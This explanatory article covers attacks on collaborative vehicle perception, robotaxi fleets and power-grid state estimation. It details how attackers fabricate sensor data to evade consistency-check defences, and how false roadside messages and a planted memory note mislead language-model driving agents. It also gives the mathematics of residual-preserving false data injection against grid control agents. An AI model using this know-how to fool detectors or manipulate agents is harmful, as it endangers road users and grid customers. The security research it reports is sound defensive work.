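*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, was the first systematic study of these attacks. It assumed an attacker who fully controls one participating car, including its software and keys, but cannot break the encryption or take over the honest cars nearby. An earlier attack by other researchers had filled the victim's view with about 56 false objects per frame, many of them off the road, which made it easy to notice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues wanted to add or remove one object at a chosen place.

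A LiDAR scan takes about 100 milliseconds, and the attacker's false data must arrive before the victim combines the data from all the cars. The attacker therefore uses one frame to prepare the false object, then adjusts it to fit the next. These calculations took up to 89 milliseconds on average.

When cars share raw points, the attacker places a digital model of a car in the scene, calculates where the laser beams would have hit it, and replaces the real points with false ones. Each beam still returns a single point, so the scan looks physically plausible. Hiding a car is harder because honest cars still send points from its surface. When the attacker replaced the car's points with points from the road, the attack worked only 5% of the time. The attacker instead surrounded the car with false points in an odd shape, optimised to stop the network from recognising the car.

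When cars share feature maps, the attacker starts with a similar false scan, but then uses a copy of the network to calculate which numbers in the map to change, and by how much, to make an object appear or disappear. The changes stay within a patch five metres square.

The researchers tested each attack in 300 simulated scenes with three to five connected cars. When the cars shared raw points, the attacks added an object in 86% of scenes and hid one in 87%. With feature maps, they added an object in 90% and hid one in 99%. With object lists, they added an object in 98.7% but hid one in only 0.3%, because an honest car's report was enough to keep the object on the list. The test for added objects was lenient, since any overlap between the false object and the target area counted as success. The attacks still worked at least 60% of the time when the network lost a tenth of all messages.

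The team also recorded data from three cars at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests at the University of Michigan, and ran the attacks on eight recorded scenes. In one scene, the victim was turning right at a green light. The attacker, more than 30 metres away, used raw points to add a moving car whose path crossed the victim's. The false car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to let it pass. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking space while a real car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 of 50 frames, and Apollo reported a collision, which happened only in software.

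### How honest cars can expose a false one

The same researchers built a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection. Each car sends the others a small map that marks every part of the road as free, occupied or unknown. The receiving car looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied. It also checks the objects it has detected from the shared data against the combined map.

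Suppose three honest cars, A, B and C, are near a crossroads with car D, which belongs to an attacker. A lorry blocks A's view of a side street, and only D can see the entrance to a yard. Both places are empty, but D reports a car in each.

| Car | Crossroads | Side street | Yard entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Free | Unknown | Unknown |
| B | Free | Free | Unknown |
| C | Unknown | Free | Unknown |
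| D | Free | Occupied | Occupied |

A can't check the side street, but B and C can both see that it is empty, so their maps contradict D's. D could avoid the contradiction by marking the street as empty, but its false sensor data would then put a car where every available map shows none, which also raises an alarm.

The check fails at the yard entrance because none of the honest cars can see it, so none of them can contradict D. A can't ignore objects that only one car reports, since a real car in the yard would produce exactly the same messages. Detecting hidden objects of this kind is the main reason for sharing data.

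More honest cars help if they look from different places. If each of *n* cars has an independent chance *p* of seeing a spot, the chance that none sees it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With three cars and a 60% chance for each, that is 6.4%. But cars queuing behind the same lorry share a blind spot, so the chance that none sees the spot can be much higher.

A also can't tell from an alarm which car sent false data. In the side street, two cars contradict one, but if C drove away, only B and D would be left to disagree. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting works poorly when honest cars are not in the majority. A also has to decide how to respond to an alarm, because if it brakes every time, D can make it brake by sending obviously false data.

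The paper's headline result is that the defence detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%, but the detection rates for individual attacks are lower, between 81% and 84%. The false alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because a small error on the map matters more for a small object. In the Mcity scenes, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. Drivers take longer than 1.5 seconds on average to take over, so the car's software would have to respond.

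Blind spots were rare in the simulations. The honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. But these scenes always contained several connected cars. If only one car in 25 has the necessary radio, as in China in 2025, there will often be no third car whose data could reveal that a report is false.

Other defences use similar comparisons. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes one that tries random groups of partners to find a group whose results agree with the car's own. It argues that designers should treat such checks as a core requirement. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) doesn't assume that the victim's own data is sound. It considers an attacker who can corrupt the feature maps of all but one car, possibly including the victim's. These defences mostly look for large disagreements, so a subtler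 attack could evade them.

### Moving a real car by half a metre

Honest cars' maps never match perfectly, so a practical defence has to ignore small differences. The attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) exploits this by slightly changing the apparent position of a real car near the victim.

They report that the 2023 defence ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. A false car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, placed on an empty road, creates a conflict of 8 square metres and sets off the alarm. If a real car of that size appears half a metre to one side of its true position, it creates a conflict of only 2 square metres on each side, which does not set off the alarm.

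The attack works on feature maps. The attacker calculates what a LiDAR scanner would record if the target car were in the false position, and converts the result into features. Honest cars still send features for the true position, so the attacker multiplies the false values to outweigh them, by a factor of two or three in the simulated tests. A small neural network then refines the result. The process takes about 36 milliseconds.

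In single-frame tests on simulated traffic, the detected position moved towards the attacker's chosen position in 94% to 98% of cases. This fits the paper's claim of over 90% success in causing detection errors, but movement towards the target is a loose measure. On a stricter measure, which requires the detected box to overlap substantially with the attacker's target, the attack succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases. On recordings of real traffic, it succeeded in about 86% of cases on the loose measure and 76% on the stricter one. Using a different network in each car did not prevent the attack. With software that translates between two networks, the attack still met the stricter standard in 87.5% of cases, because the software translated the false position too.

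With the shift limited to half a metre, the best existing defence in the paper's main comparison detected 11% of attacks at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, detected 80%. Several older methods compare entire feature maps, which have about 140,000 locations. The attack changes only around 50 of them, so averaging hides the difference. PoseGuard first selects objects that could affect the car's planned path, then keeps those whose shared position does not match the car's own sensor data. It compares only the features around these objects, where the attacker's amplified values stand out.

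The 80% figure depends on that amplification. Without it, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of attacks in the single-frame simulations, while the attack still met the stricter standard in 42% to 68% of cases. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard could therefore skip the amplification and succeed less often, but with a much smaller risk of detection. PoseGuard also did less well on real recordings, catching about 50% of the half-metre attacks. The researchers describe it as a way to limit attackers rather than a guaranteed cure.

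### Why a wrong detection often doesn't become a wrong manoeuvre

A driverless car doesn't normally brake as soon as its neural network detects an object. In the systems that Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied, a tracking program first links detections from successive frames and estimates each object's motion. A second neural network predicts where the object will go over the next two seconds. The planner brakes only if that path comes too close to the car's own.

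An error can disappear at any of these steps. A false detection in a single frame lasts a tenth of a second, and the tracker may smooth it out. A false object several lanes away doesn't affect the car's path. This limits attacks that hide their errors in the victim's blind spots, because those tend to be some distance away. In a typical example from earlier research, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim.

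Small position errors can also grow when they are used to predict a car's path. If a neighbouring car seems to move half a metre sideways in three frames, or 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. At that speed it would move 3.3 metres in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. The tracker doesn't accept every measurement unchanged, but the experiments showed a similar effect. Half-metre shifts caused about 1.4 metres of tracking error, and typically 3 to 5 metres of error in the predicted path.

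Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested the consequences in 102 simulated scenes and 45 recorded from real traffic. They counted a scene as dangerous if the target's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. Depending on the network and on what the attacker knew, 19% to 50% of the simulated scenes were dangerous, compared with 7% to 11% of the real recordings. The paper's headline figure of "up to 50%" is therefore the attacker's best result in simulation.

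The victim car could not react in these replayed scenes, so the researchers also ran a simulation in which it could. When they made a car in the next lane seem to move into the victim's path, the victim braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 runs. On average, it lost about half its speed within a second. When they made a stopped car that was partly blocking the lane seem to be out of the way, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst case, it was 0.1 seconds from a collision while still travelling at 22 km/h. The samples were small and the speeds low, but the results show that errors in the shared data can affect how a car drives.

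The steps between detection and braking therefore stop many attacks, though their designers didn't intend them for security. But an attacker can wait for a suitable moment, and 85% of the simulated scenes the researchers considered had a car close enough to the victim for an attacker to use. The researchers tested open-source research software that runs a separate program for each step. Commercial cars may have other defences, and a car that uses one network for all the steps may respond differently.

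### Planners that read summaries

Some researchers want to add language models to this chain. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) analyses a design with two language-model agents. One interprets what the passenger wants, and the other proposes a driving strategy, such as a target speed. A safety check with fixed rules, a form of runtime assurance, then rejects any proposal that breaks physical or legal limits.

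The strategy agent receives a summary of sensor data and radio messages instead of the raw data, and the summary may omit disagreements between the sources. A false object or road closure can therefore reach the agent as part of a coherent description. The agent can reason correctly from that description and still choose the wrong action. This attack differs from prompt injection because the text contains false facts instead of instructions.

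Eslami and Yu tried this with Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. A false message from a roadside unit said that maintenance work had reduced the speed limit from 80 to 40 km/h. In one scenario the agent's target speed fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and the safety check approved the change because it treats slow driving as safe. But a car that crawls or stops in moving traffic can be a hazard, as stalled robotaxis have shown.

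A careful human driver would also slow down for a notice like this, so the result shows more about false messages than about language models. A scenario on a residential street reveals more about language models. The agent cut its target speed from 45 to 9 km/h after reading a false description of "community initiatives", which a conventional planner that looks only for a numerical speed limit would probably have ignored. In a separate test, the researchers planted a false note in the first agent's memory saying that the car should stay below about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. Target speeds of 80 to 90 km/h fell to between 30 and 60 km/h in eight scenarios. These tests measured only the speeds the agents proposed, not how a car would drive.

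Eslami and Yu recommend catching false summaries by comparing information across sensors, over time and with maps. They also suggest recording which sources influenced each proposal so investigators can trace a mistake. They would keep the fixed-rule safety check as the last step, even though it can't detect a false but physically safe instruction.

The paper also scores the severity of 15 threats in six settings, which vary by who drives and how capable the agents are. Each threat gets one to four points on each of four criteria: its effect on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it lasts and how much it distorts the agents' goals. False messages between agents, for example, score 6 out of 16 in a human-driven car with simple agents and 14 in a driverless car with highly capable ones. These scores are expert judgements, not measurements of how often attacks succeed or how much harm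 they do. They may help engineers decide what to test first, but a threat that scores 14 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 7.

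## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. It steers and brakes by itself, but its operator's servers assign its trips, and remote staff help in ambiguous situations. A false object in shared sensor data affects only the cars near the attacker, whereas a fault in the operator's servers, communications or staffing can stop cars across a city. Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Nobody has reported an attack in either case, but both show the kind of disruption an attacker could try to cause.

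### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 9 p.m., police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the middle of the road. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. A later Chinese article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimates 80 to 100.

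Some cars stopped on ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. Their doors opened, but passengers in the middle lane were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). Customer service did not answer his calls, and after half an hour an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and it took more than 20 phone calls to reach anyone, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

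Baidu's Wuhan fleet has hundreds of cars according to the Los Angeles Times, more than 500 according to TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'*, and more than 1,000 according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The 100 stopped cars could be about a fifth of the fleet or less than a tenth. Some of the other cars may have been parked at the time, so it isn't clear whether every working car stopped.

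The cause is still officially unexplained. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The Chinese article that estimates 80 to 100 cars presents this explanation as fact but gives no source. Lu's experience also fits the explanation, because his car was still able to pull off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded. None of this evidence explains why the link would have failed.

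Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April and ordered a safety review of the industry. They resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By early August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

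The San Francisco stoppage is better documented, because California's utilities regulator questioned Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. The timeline below combines the answers Waymo (2026) filed with the regulator, the city's response in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes.

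- **12:00 p.m.** The first traffic lights fail. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable problems for several hours.
- **2:20 p.m.** Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic.
- **About 5:00 p.m.** The cars' requests for remote help rise far above normal, and replies slow down.
- **5:14 p.m.** An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes.
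- **5:46 p.m.** The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine.
- **5:55 p.m.** Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park its cars or recall them to depots.
- **8:24 p.m.** The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Although the cars use machine learning to drive, Waymo attributes the stoppage to this procedure, which people had chosen. Engineers interviewed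 in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) suspected that weak mobile service had also kept some cars from reaching the assistants, a possibility Waymo's explanation doesn't mention.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, but some reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), counted the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the company told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had collected 62 cars. Waymo treats the duration and location of each stop as confidential, so the city can't determine how many cars were stopped at the same time.

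The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city also received 42 reports of incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling new trips did not immediately clear the streets. The city says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

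### How a shared fault changes the odds

Common-mode failures are very different from ordinary breakdowns, which rarely stop many cars at once. If a hypothetical city has 1,000 robotaxis and each one fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, about 10 cars stop on a typical day. The number rarely exceeds 20, and the chance of 100 or more on the same day is less than 1 in 10⁶⁰.

Now suppose all 1,000 cars also need a shared service, such as a server that checks their permission to drive, and that this service fails on 0.1% of days. The whole fleet then stops about once every three years. On average, this adds only one stopped car per day to the 10 that stop independently. An operator who looks only at the average would hardly notice the service's failures, although they cause every citywide stoppage.

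This kind of failure can happen without a shared server. In San Francisco, hundreds of cars followed the same rule and met the same unusual condition on the same evening. The once-in-three-years figure applies only to accidents. An attacker who can disable the shared service can choose when to do it, and may pick a day when the city is already dealing with an emergency.

### When stopping becomes the hazard

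Stopping is a sensible fallback for one malfunctioning car on a quiet street, where other drivers can go around it and a technician can collect it. Stopping is much more dangerous on a ring road, where drivers behind don't expect a stationary car in the middle lane.

When hundreds of cars stop, they may block other traffic, and the jam delays the crews sent to collect them. Six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises public records obtained by the magazine Fast Company. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stoppage an "operational management failure", as Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports. A car that stops and requests assistance is behaving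 as intended, but the operator must be able to help every car that does this.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars across the United States, KQED reported in March 2026. That is about one for every 43 cars, which can work as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty, each request takes 30 seconds, and 20 requests arrive in a normal minute. The assistants can answer 40 a minute, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an assistant. The operator would need 10 more assistants just to stop the queue from growing.

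An attacker could therefore stop many cars without breaking into any of them. They could attack the mobile network, the operator's servers or the traffic lights, for example, or flood the remote staff with false requests.

### Remedies and who has adopted them

A car that loses contact with its operator could find a safe place and pull over by itself. China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require driverless cars to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with their onboard systems. The drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June 2026, according to the Chinese article published 100 days after the Wuhan stoppage. Baidu has not said publicly whether its cars can now do this.

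Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dark traffic lights, so they need help less often in a power cut. The mark also gives attackers a new input to target, because a false one could make cars cross junctions with fewer human checks.

Operators can also keep spare remote capacity. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. But at a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how many people it had added. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations.

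Under rules adopted in California, companies must respond to calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can declare zones that driverless cars must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies have two minutes to direct their cars out. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

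The December stoppage shows why the city wanted such powers. Dispatchers sent driverless-car companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid a fire on Grant Avenue. A Waymo car still blocked a fire crew, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo. But the new zones create a trust boundary. A forged order could send hundreds of cars onto the same few streets, so companies need to verify who sent each order and whether it is plausible. The 30-second rule doesn't cover the cars' own requests, which were the bottleneck in December.

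A second communication link would protect against the kind of failure that Zhu suspects in Wuhan. If two independent links each fail on 0.1% of days, both fail on one day in a million. But two mobile networks are not independent if their masts rely on the same power supply. Neither Baidu nor Waymo appears to have announced a new backup link since the stoppages. The California DMV (2026) has at least recognised the risk of attack in draft rules that define cyber security to include communications, backend logistics and remote assistance as well as the car.

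Staggered updates limit the damage from faulty software. An operator that first updates 10 of its 1,000 cars can discover a fault before it reaches the other 990. But a fault that appears only during a blackout would probably go unnoticed in those 10 cars. Waymo described its changes after December as "fleet-wide updates" and did not say whether it introduced them in stages.

Another option is to put fewer cars on the road when trouble is likely. California's regulator can now limit how many cars a company operates, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather, according to CDLLife. San Francisco has asked the state to also require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet.

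Waymo's later record is mixed. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). The company reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused service at about 11 a.m. as streets flooded. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). The disruption was much smaller than in December, but operators get more warning of a storm than of a substation fire.

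## Power grid controllers and measurements falsified to look consistent

Unlike a robotaxi, a power grid has no safe way to stop, so its operators must keep it running using readings from distant meters. Some of those readings are always slightly wrong, so control centres use more meters than they need and check whether the readings agree. In 2009 three computer scientists showed that an attacker who knows the grid well enough can falsify several readings so that they still agree. This is a form of false data injection, an attack that corrupts the measurements or messages a decision program relies on but leaves the program itself intact. The check follows fixed mathematical rules, but researchers are developing learning agents that would act on its results. The attackers who damaged equipment at Polish wind, solar and heat plants in December 2025 used much simpler methods.

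### How a control centre checks its meters

The lines of a grid meet at points called buses. To monitor the grid, a control centre needs the voltage angle at each bus, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus. In the simplified DC model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Once the control centre knows every angle, it can calculate the flow on every line, including lines without a meter.

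Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relationship as

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of *n* unknown angles, *z* is the list of *m* meter readings and *e* is the list of meter errors. The matrix *H* depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Multiplying it by any set of angles gives the readings that perfect meters would show. Because there are more readings than angles, usually no set of angles matches them all exactly, so the control centre calculates the best fit, x̂:

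x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The matrix *W* gives accurate meters more weight. The control centre then calculates the residual, *z* − *H*x̂, the difference between the actual readings and those predicted by the estimate. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms.

For example, suppose a small grid has a reference bus and two others, bus 1 and bus 2, with a line between each pair. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to the reference bus, meter 2 the flow from bus 2 to the reference bus, and meter 3 the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. With angles in radians and flows in units of 100 megawatts (MW), let

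*H* = [[10, 0], [0, 10], [10, −10]]

Each pair of numbers is one meter's row. The third row is the first minus the second, so reading 3 should equal reading 1 minus reading 2. The table shows the results for true angles of 0.05 and 0.02, with equally weighted meters that are otherwise perfect.

| Situation | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated angles | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
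| All readings true | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.050 and 0.020 | 0 |
| Meter 2 reads too high | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.053 and 0.027 | 0.058 |
| Coordinated attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.050 and 0.030 | 0 |

The faulty meter produces a residual, which raises an alarm if the threshold is below 0.058. With only one spare meter, the control centre can't tell which of the three is wrong. Real grids have many more spare readings, so engineers can often identify the bad one, remove it and repeat the calculation.

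### An attack that leaves the residual unchanged

In the last row of the table, the attacker has changed two readings together. The attacker first chose an error to introduce into the angles, *c* = (0, 0.01), and then calculated how much to add to each reading:

*a* = *Hc* = (0, 10 × 0.01, −10 × 0.01) = (0, 0.1, −0.1)

The control centre now estimates that the line from bus 1 to bus 2 carries 20 MW, when it actually carries 30 MW. If the line's safe limit were 25 MW, the line would be overloaded without triggering an alarm.

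Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any grid described by the DC model and any error *c*. The false readings are *z* + *Hc*. Putting them into the formula for the best fit gives

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = x̂ + *c*

The new residual is therefore

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂

This is the same as the old residual, so if the true readings passed the test, the false ones will too. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes testing each meter's residual separately as standard alongside the test of the total. Neither this nor a lower threshold helps, because the false readings are exactly what the same meters would have shown if the angles really had been different.

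Protecting meters 1 and 2 blocks every attack of this kind on the small grid. If the attacker can't change reading 1, then 10*c*₁ = 0, so *c*₁ is zero. If the attacker can't change reading 2 either, *c*₂ is also zero. That leaves no error to introduce, so *a* = *Hc* = 0. The attacker can still change reading 3 alone, but this produces a residual.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set contains just enough meters to determine all the angles. In a standard test grid with 300 buses, that would still be 299 of the 1,122 meters. The protection also has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the control centre.

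Even then, an attacker can introduce small errors that stay below the alarm threshold. The longer journal version of Liu, Ning and Reiter's paper, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), shows how to combine such errors with the original attack to increase its effect.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attacker has to know *H* and be able to change enough readings before the control centre uses them. Access to any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is always enough to construct an undetectable attack. That is two meters in the small grid and 824 in the 300-bus grid. An attacker who can choose the meters needs only four at the 300-bus grid's weakest point, and in 2009 an ordinary computer could find a suitable set of four in about 0.11 seconds. Introducing a specific error into one chosen angle takes ten meters in most cases.

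Getting the access needed for an attack is harder than calculating the false measurements. Liu and colleagues note in the 2011 version of their paper that *H* changes often, as equipment fails or is taken out for maintenance, and that usually only the control centre has the current *H*. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The DC model also becomes inaccurate on large grids, so an attack based on it may have limited effect there.

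Later research has reduced how much the attacker needs to know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) describes an attack that requires knowing only the layout of the part of the grid under attack, not the properties of its lines. Instead of using equations, an attacker could train a neural network on old meter readings to generate false ones that look normal. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) reports tests of this type of method in which the attacker controlled between 10% and 100% of the sensors. The best detector in each run missed the attack 72.7% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for an older attack method. The detectors included neural networks designed around the physics of the grid. The attacker must still gain control of the sensors by other means.

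### When a trained agent acts on the estimate

In most control rooms, people decide how to act on the estimate of the grid's state, and Liu and colleagues note that an experienced operator might notice something odd. A trained agent that acts by itself removes this check. The attacker then only has to move the agent's input to a point where it makes a bad decision, even if the false readings would not look plausible to a person.

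The residual test still constrains the attacker. To pass it perfectly, the changes to the readings must have the form *Hc*, which rules out most changes that would confuse a neural network. An agent that switches lines on and off also changes *H* with each action, so the attacker has to track those changes. Most experiments on learning agents omit this constraint and only limit how far the attacker can change each reading, so their results are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

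The agents in these experiments use reinforcement learning. They try actions in a simulator, receive a score for each result and learn to choose actions that score well.

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained an agent to keep voltages within 5% of their normal value on a simulated local network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Once an hour, the agent adjusted solar inverters, batteries, transformers and capacitor banks. The attacker knew everything about the agent and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal value. In a simple attack, the attacker calculated which direction to shift the readings to push the agent most strongly towards the action it rated lowest, then shifted them in one step. A stronger attack used 20 small steps and repeated the calculation at each one.

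The grid had 650 voltage violations over 50 simulated days without an attack, 3,000 with the simple attack and 5,437 with the stronger one. The stronger attack was also less conspicuous because it pushed 44% of the altered readings to the maximum allowed change, compared with 92% for the simple attack.

Chung and Zhang then trained new agents on a mixture of true and falsified readings, a defence called adversarial training. An agent trained against the simple attack had no violations under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. An agent trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either, and it scored slightly better than the original agent when there was no attack. This is a good result, but the test attacks were of the same types, with the same limits, as those in training, so an attacker who studied the new agent might find a different method. However, the 10% limit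 favoured the attacker, since it is twice the deviation that the network's rules allow.

A different kind of agent relieves overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) attacked one on a 14-bus grid in the open-source simulator Grid2Op. The attackers couldn't see inside the agent and could change only the readings it received, not the grid itself. Each simulation ran in five-minute steps until the grid failed or 28 simulated days had passed.

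Random faults did little harm unless a new one appeared at every step. An attacker that made calculated changes of up to 10% at every step did even less harm, altering fewer than two of the agent's decisions per thousand steps. But a third attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere, altered about 53 per thousand steps. With this attacker, the grid survived for less than 30% of its normal time.

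Good timing probably explains part of the difference, but the trained attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which the attacker limited to 10% could not do. A simple check for impossible values, or the residual test, might catch many of those changes. Tjhay and colleagues proposed ways to measure the damage but did not test a defence.

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined whether an attack would be noticeable. Their agent charged and discharged the battery of one simulated building, using real weather and consumption data. The attacker could read the agent's parameters and alter its inputs. The most damaging attack more than tripled the building's electricity use, but the false readings were obviously wrong. A subtler attack did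 less damage, but when its changes were small enough, standard statistical tests could not distinguish the false readings from real ones. The attack was still visible in how much the readings jumped from one moment to the next, so a detector that looks at sequences is more likely to catch it than one that looks at each reading alone.

Restricting the agent to a fixed set of charging levels, instead of letting it choose any value, reduced the effect of an attack by about three quarters. Adversarial training also helped. Both defences are easy to adopt, but they were tested on only one building. The danger to a grid comes from altering many loads together, for instance through an agent that runs a fleet of batteries. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of the total load could start a cascading failure by choosing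 the right moment.

Another defence is to check the agent's orders instead of its inputs. *FLARE* (2026) tested modestly sized language models that proposed switching actions to restore power on a damaged local network, using incomplete or faulty observations. As a form of runtime assurance, the system calculated the physical effects of each proposal before carrying it out. It rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe, and it carried out no unsafe action. The test involved no attacker, however. If the safety check starts from the same falsified estimate as the agent, it can approve an action that overloads a line. The check needs at least some readings that the attacker can't falsify, which is another reason to protect a basic set of meters.

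### Whether such agents run live grids

None of the agents attacked in these experiments runs a live grid. Tjhay and colleagues describe theirs as an assistant whose recommendations a human dispatcher can accept, question or ignore. The dispatcher usually has time to do this when decisions are five minutes apart, or an hour apart for voltage control, unlike the Spanish operators in the final seconds before the 2025 blackout. But a dispatcher who sees only the falsified estimate may find the agent's bad advice reasonable.

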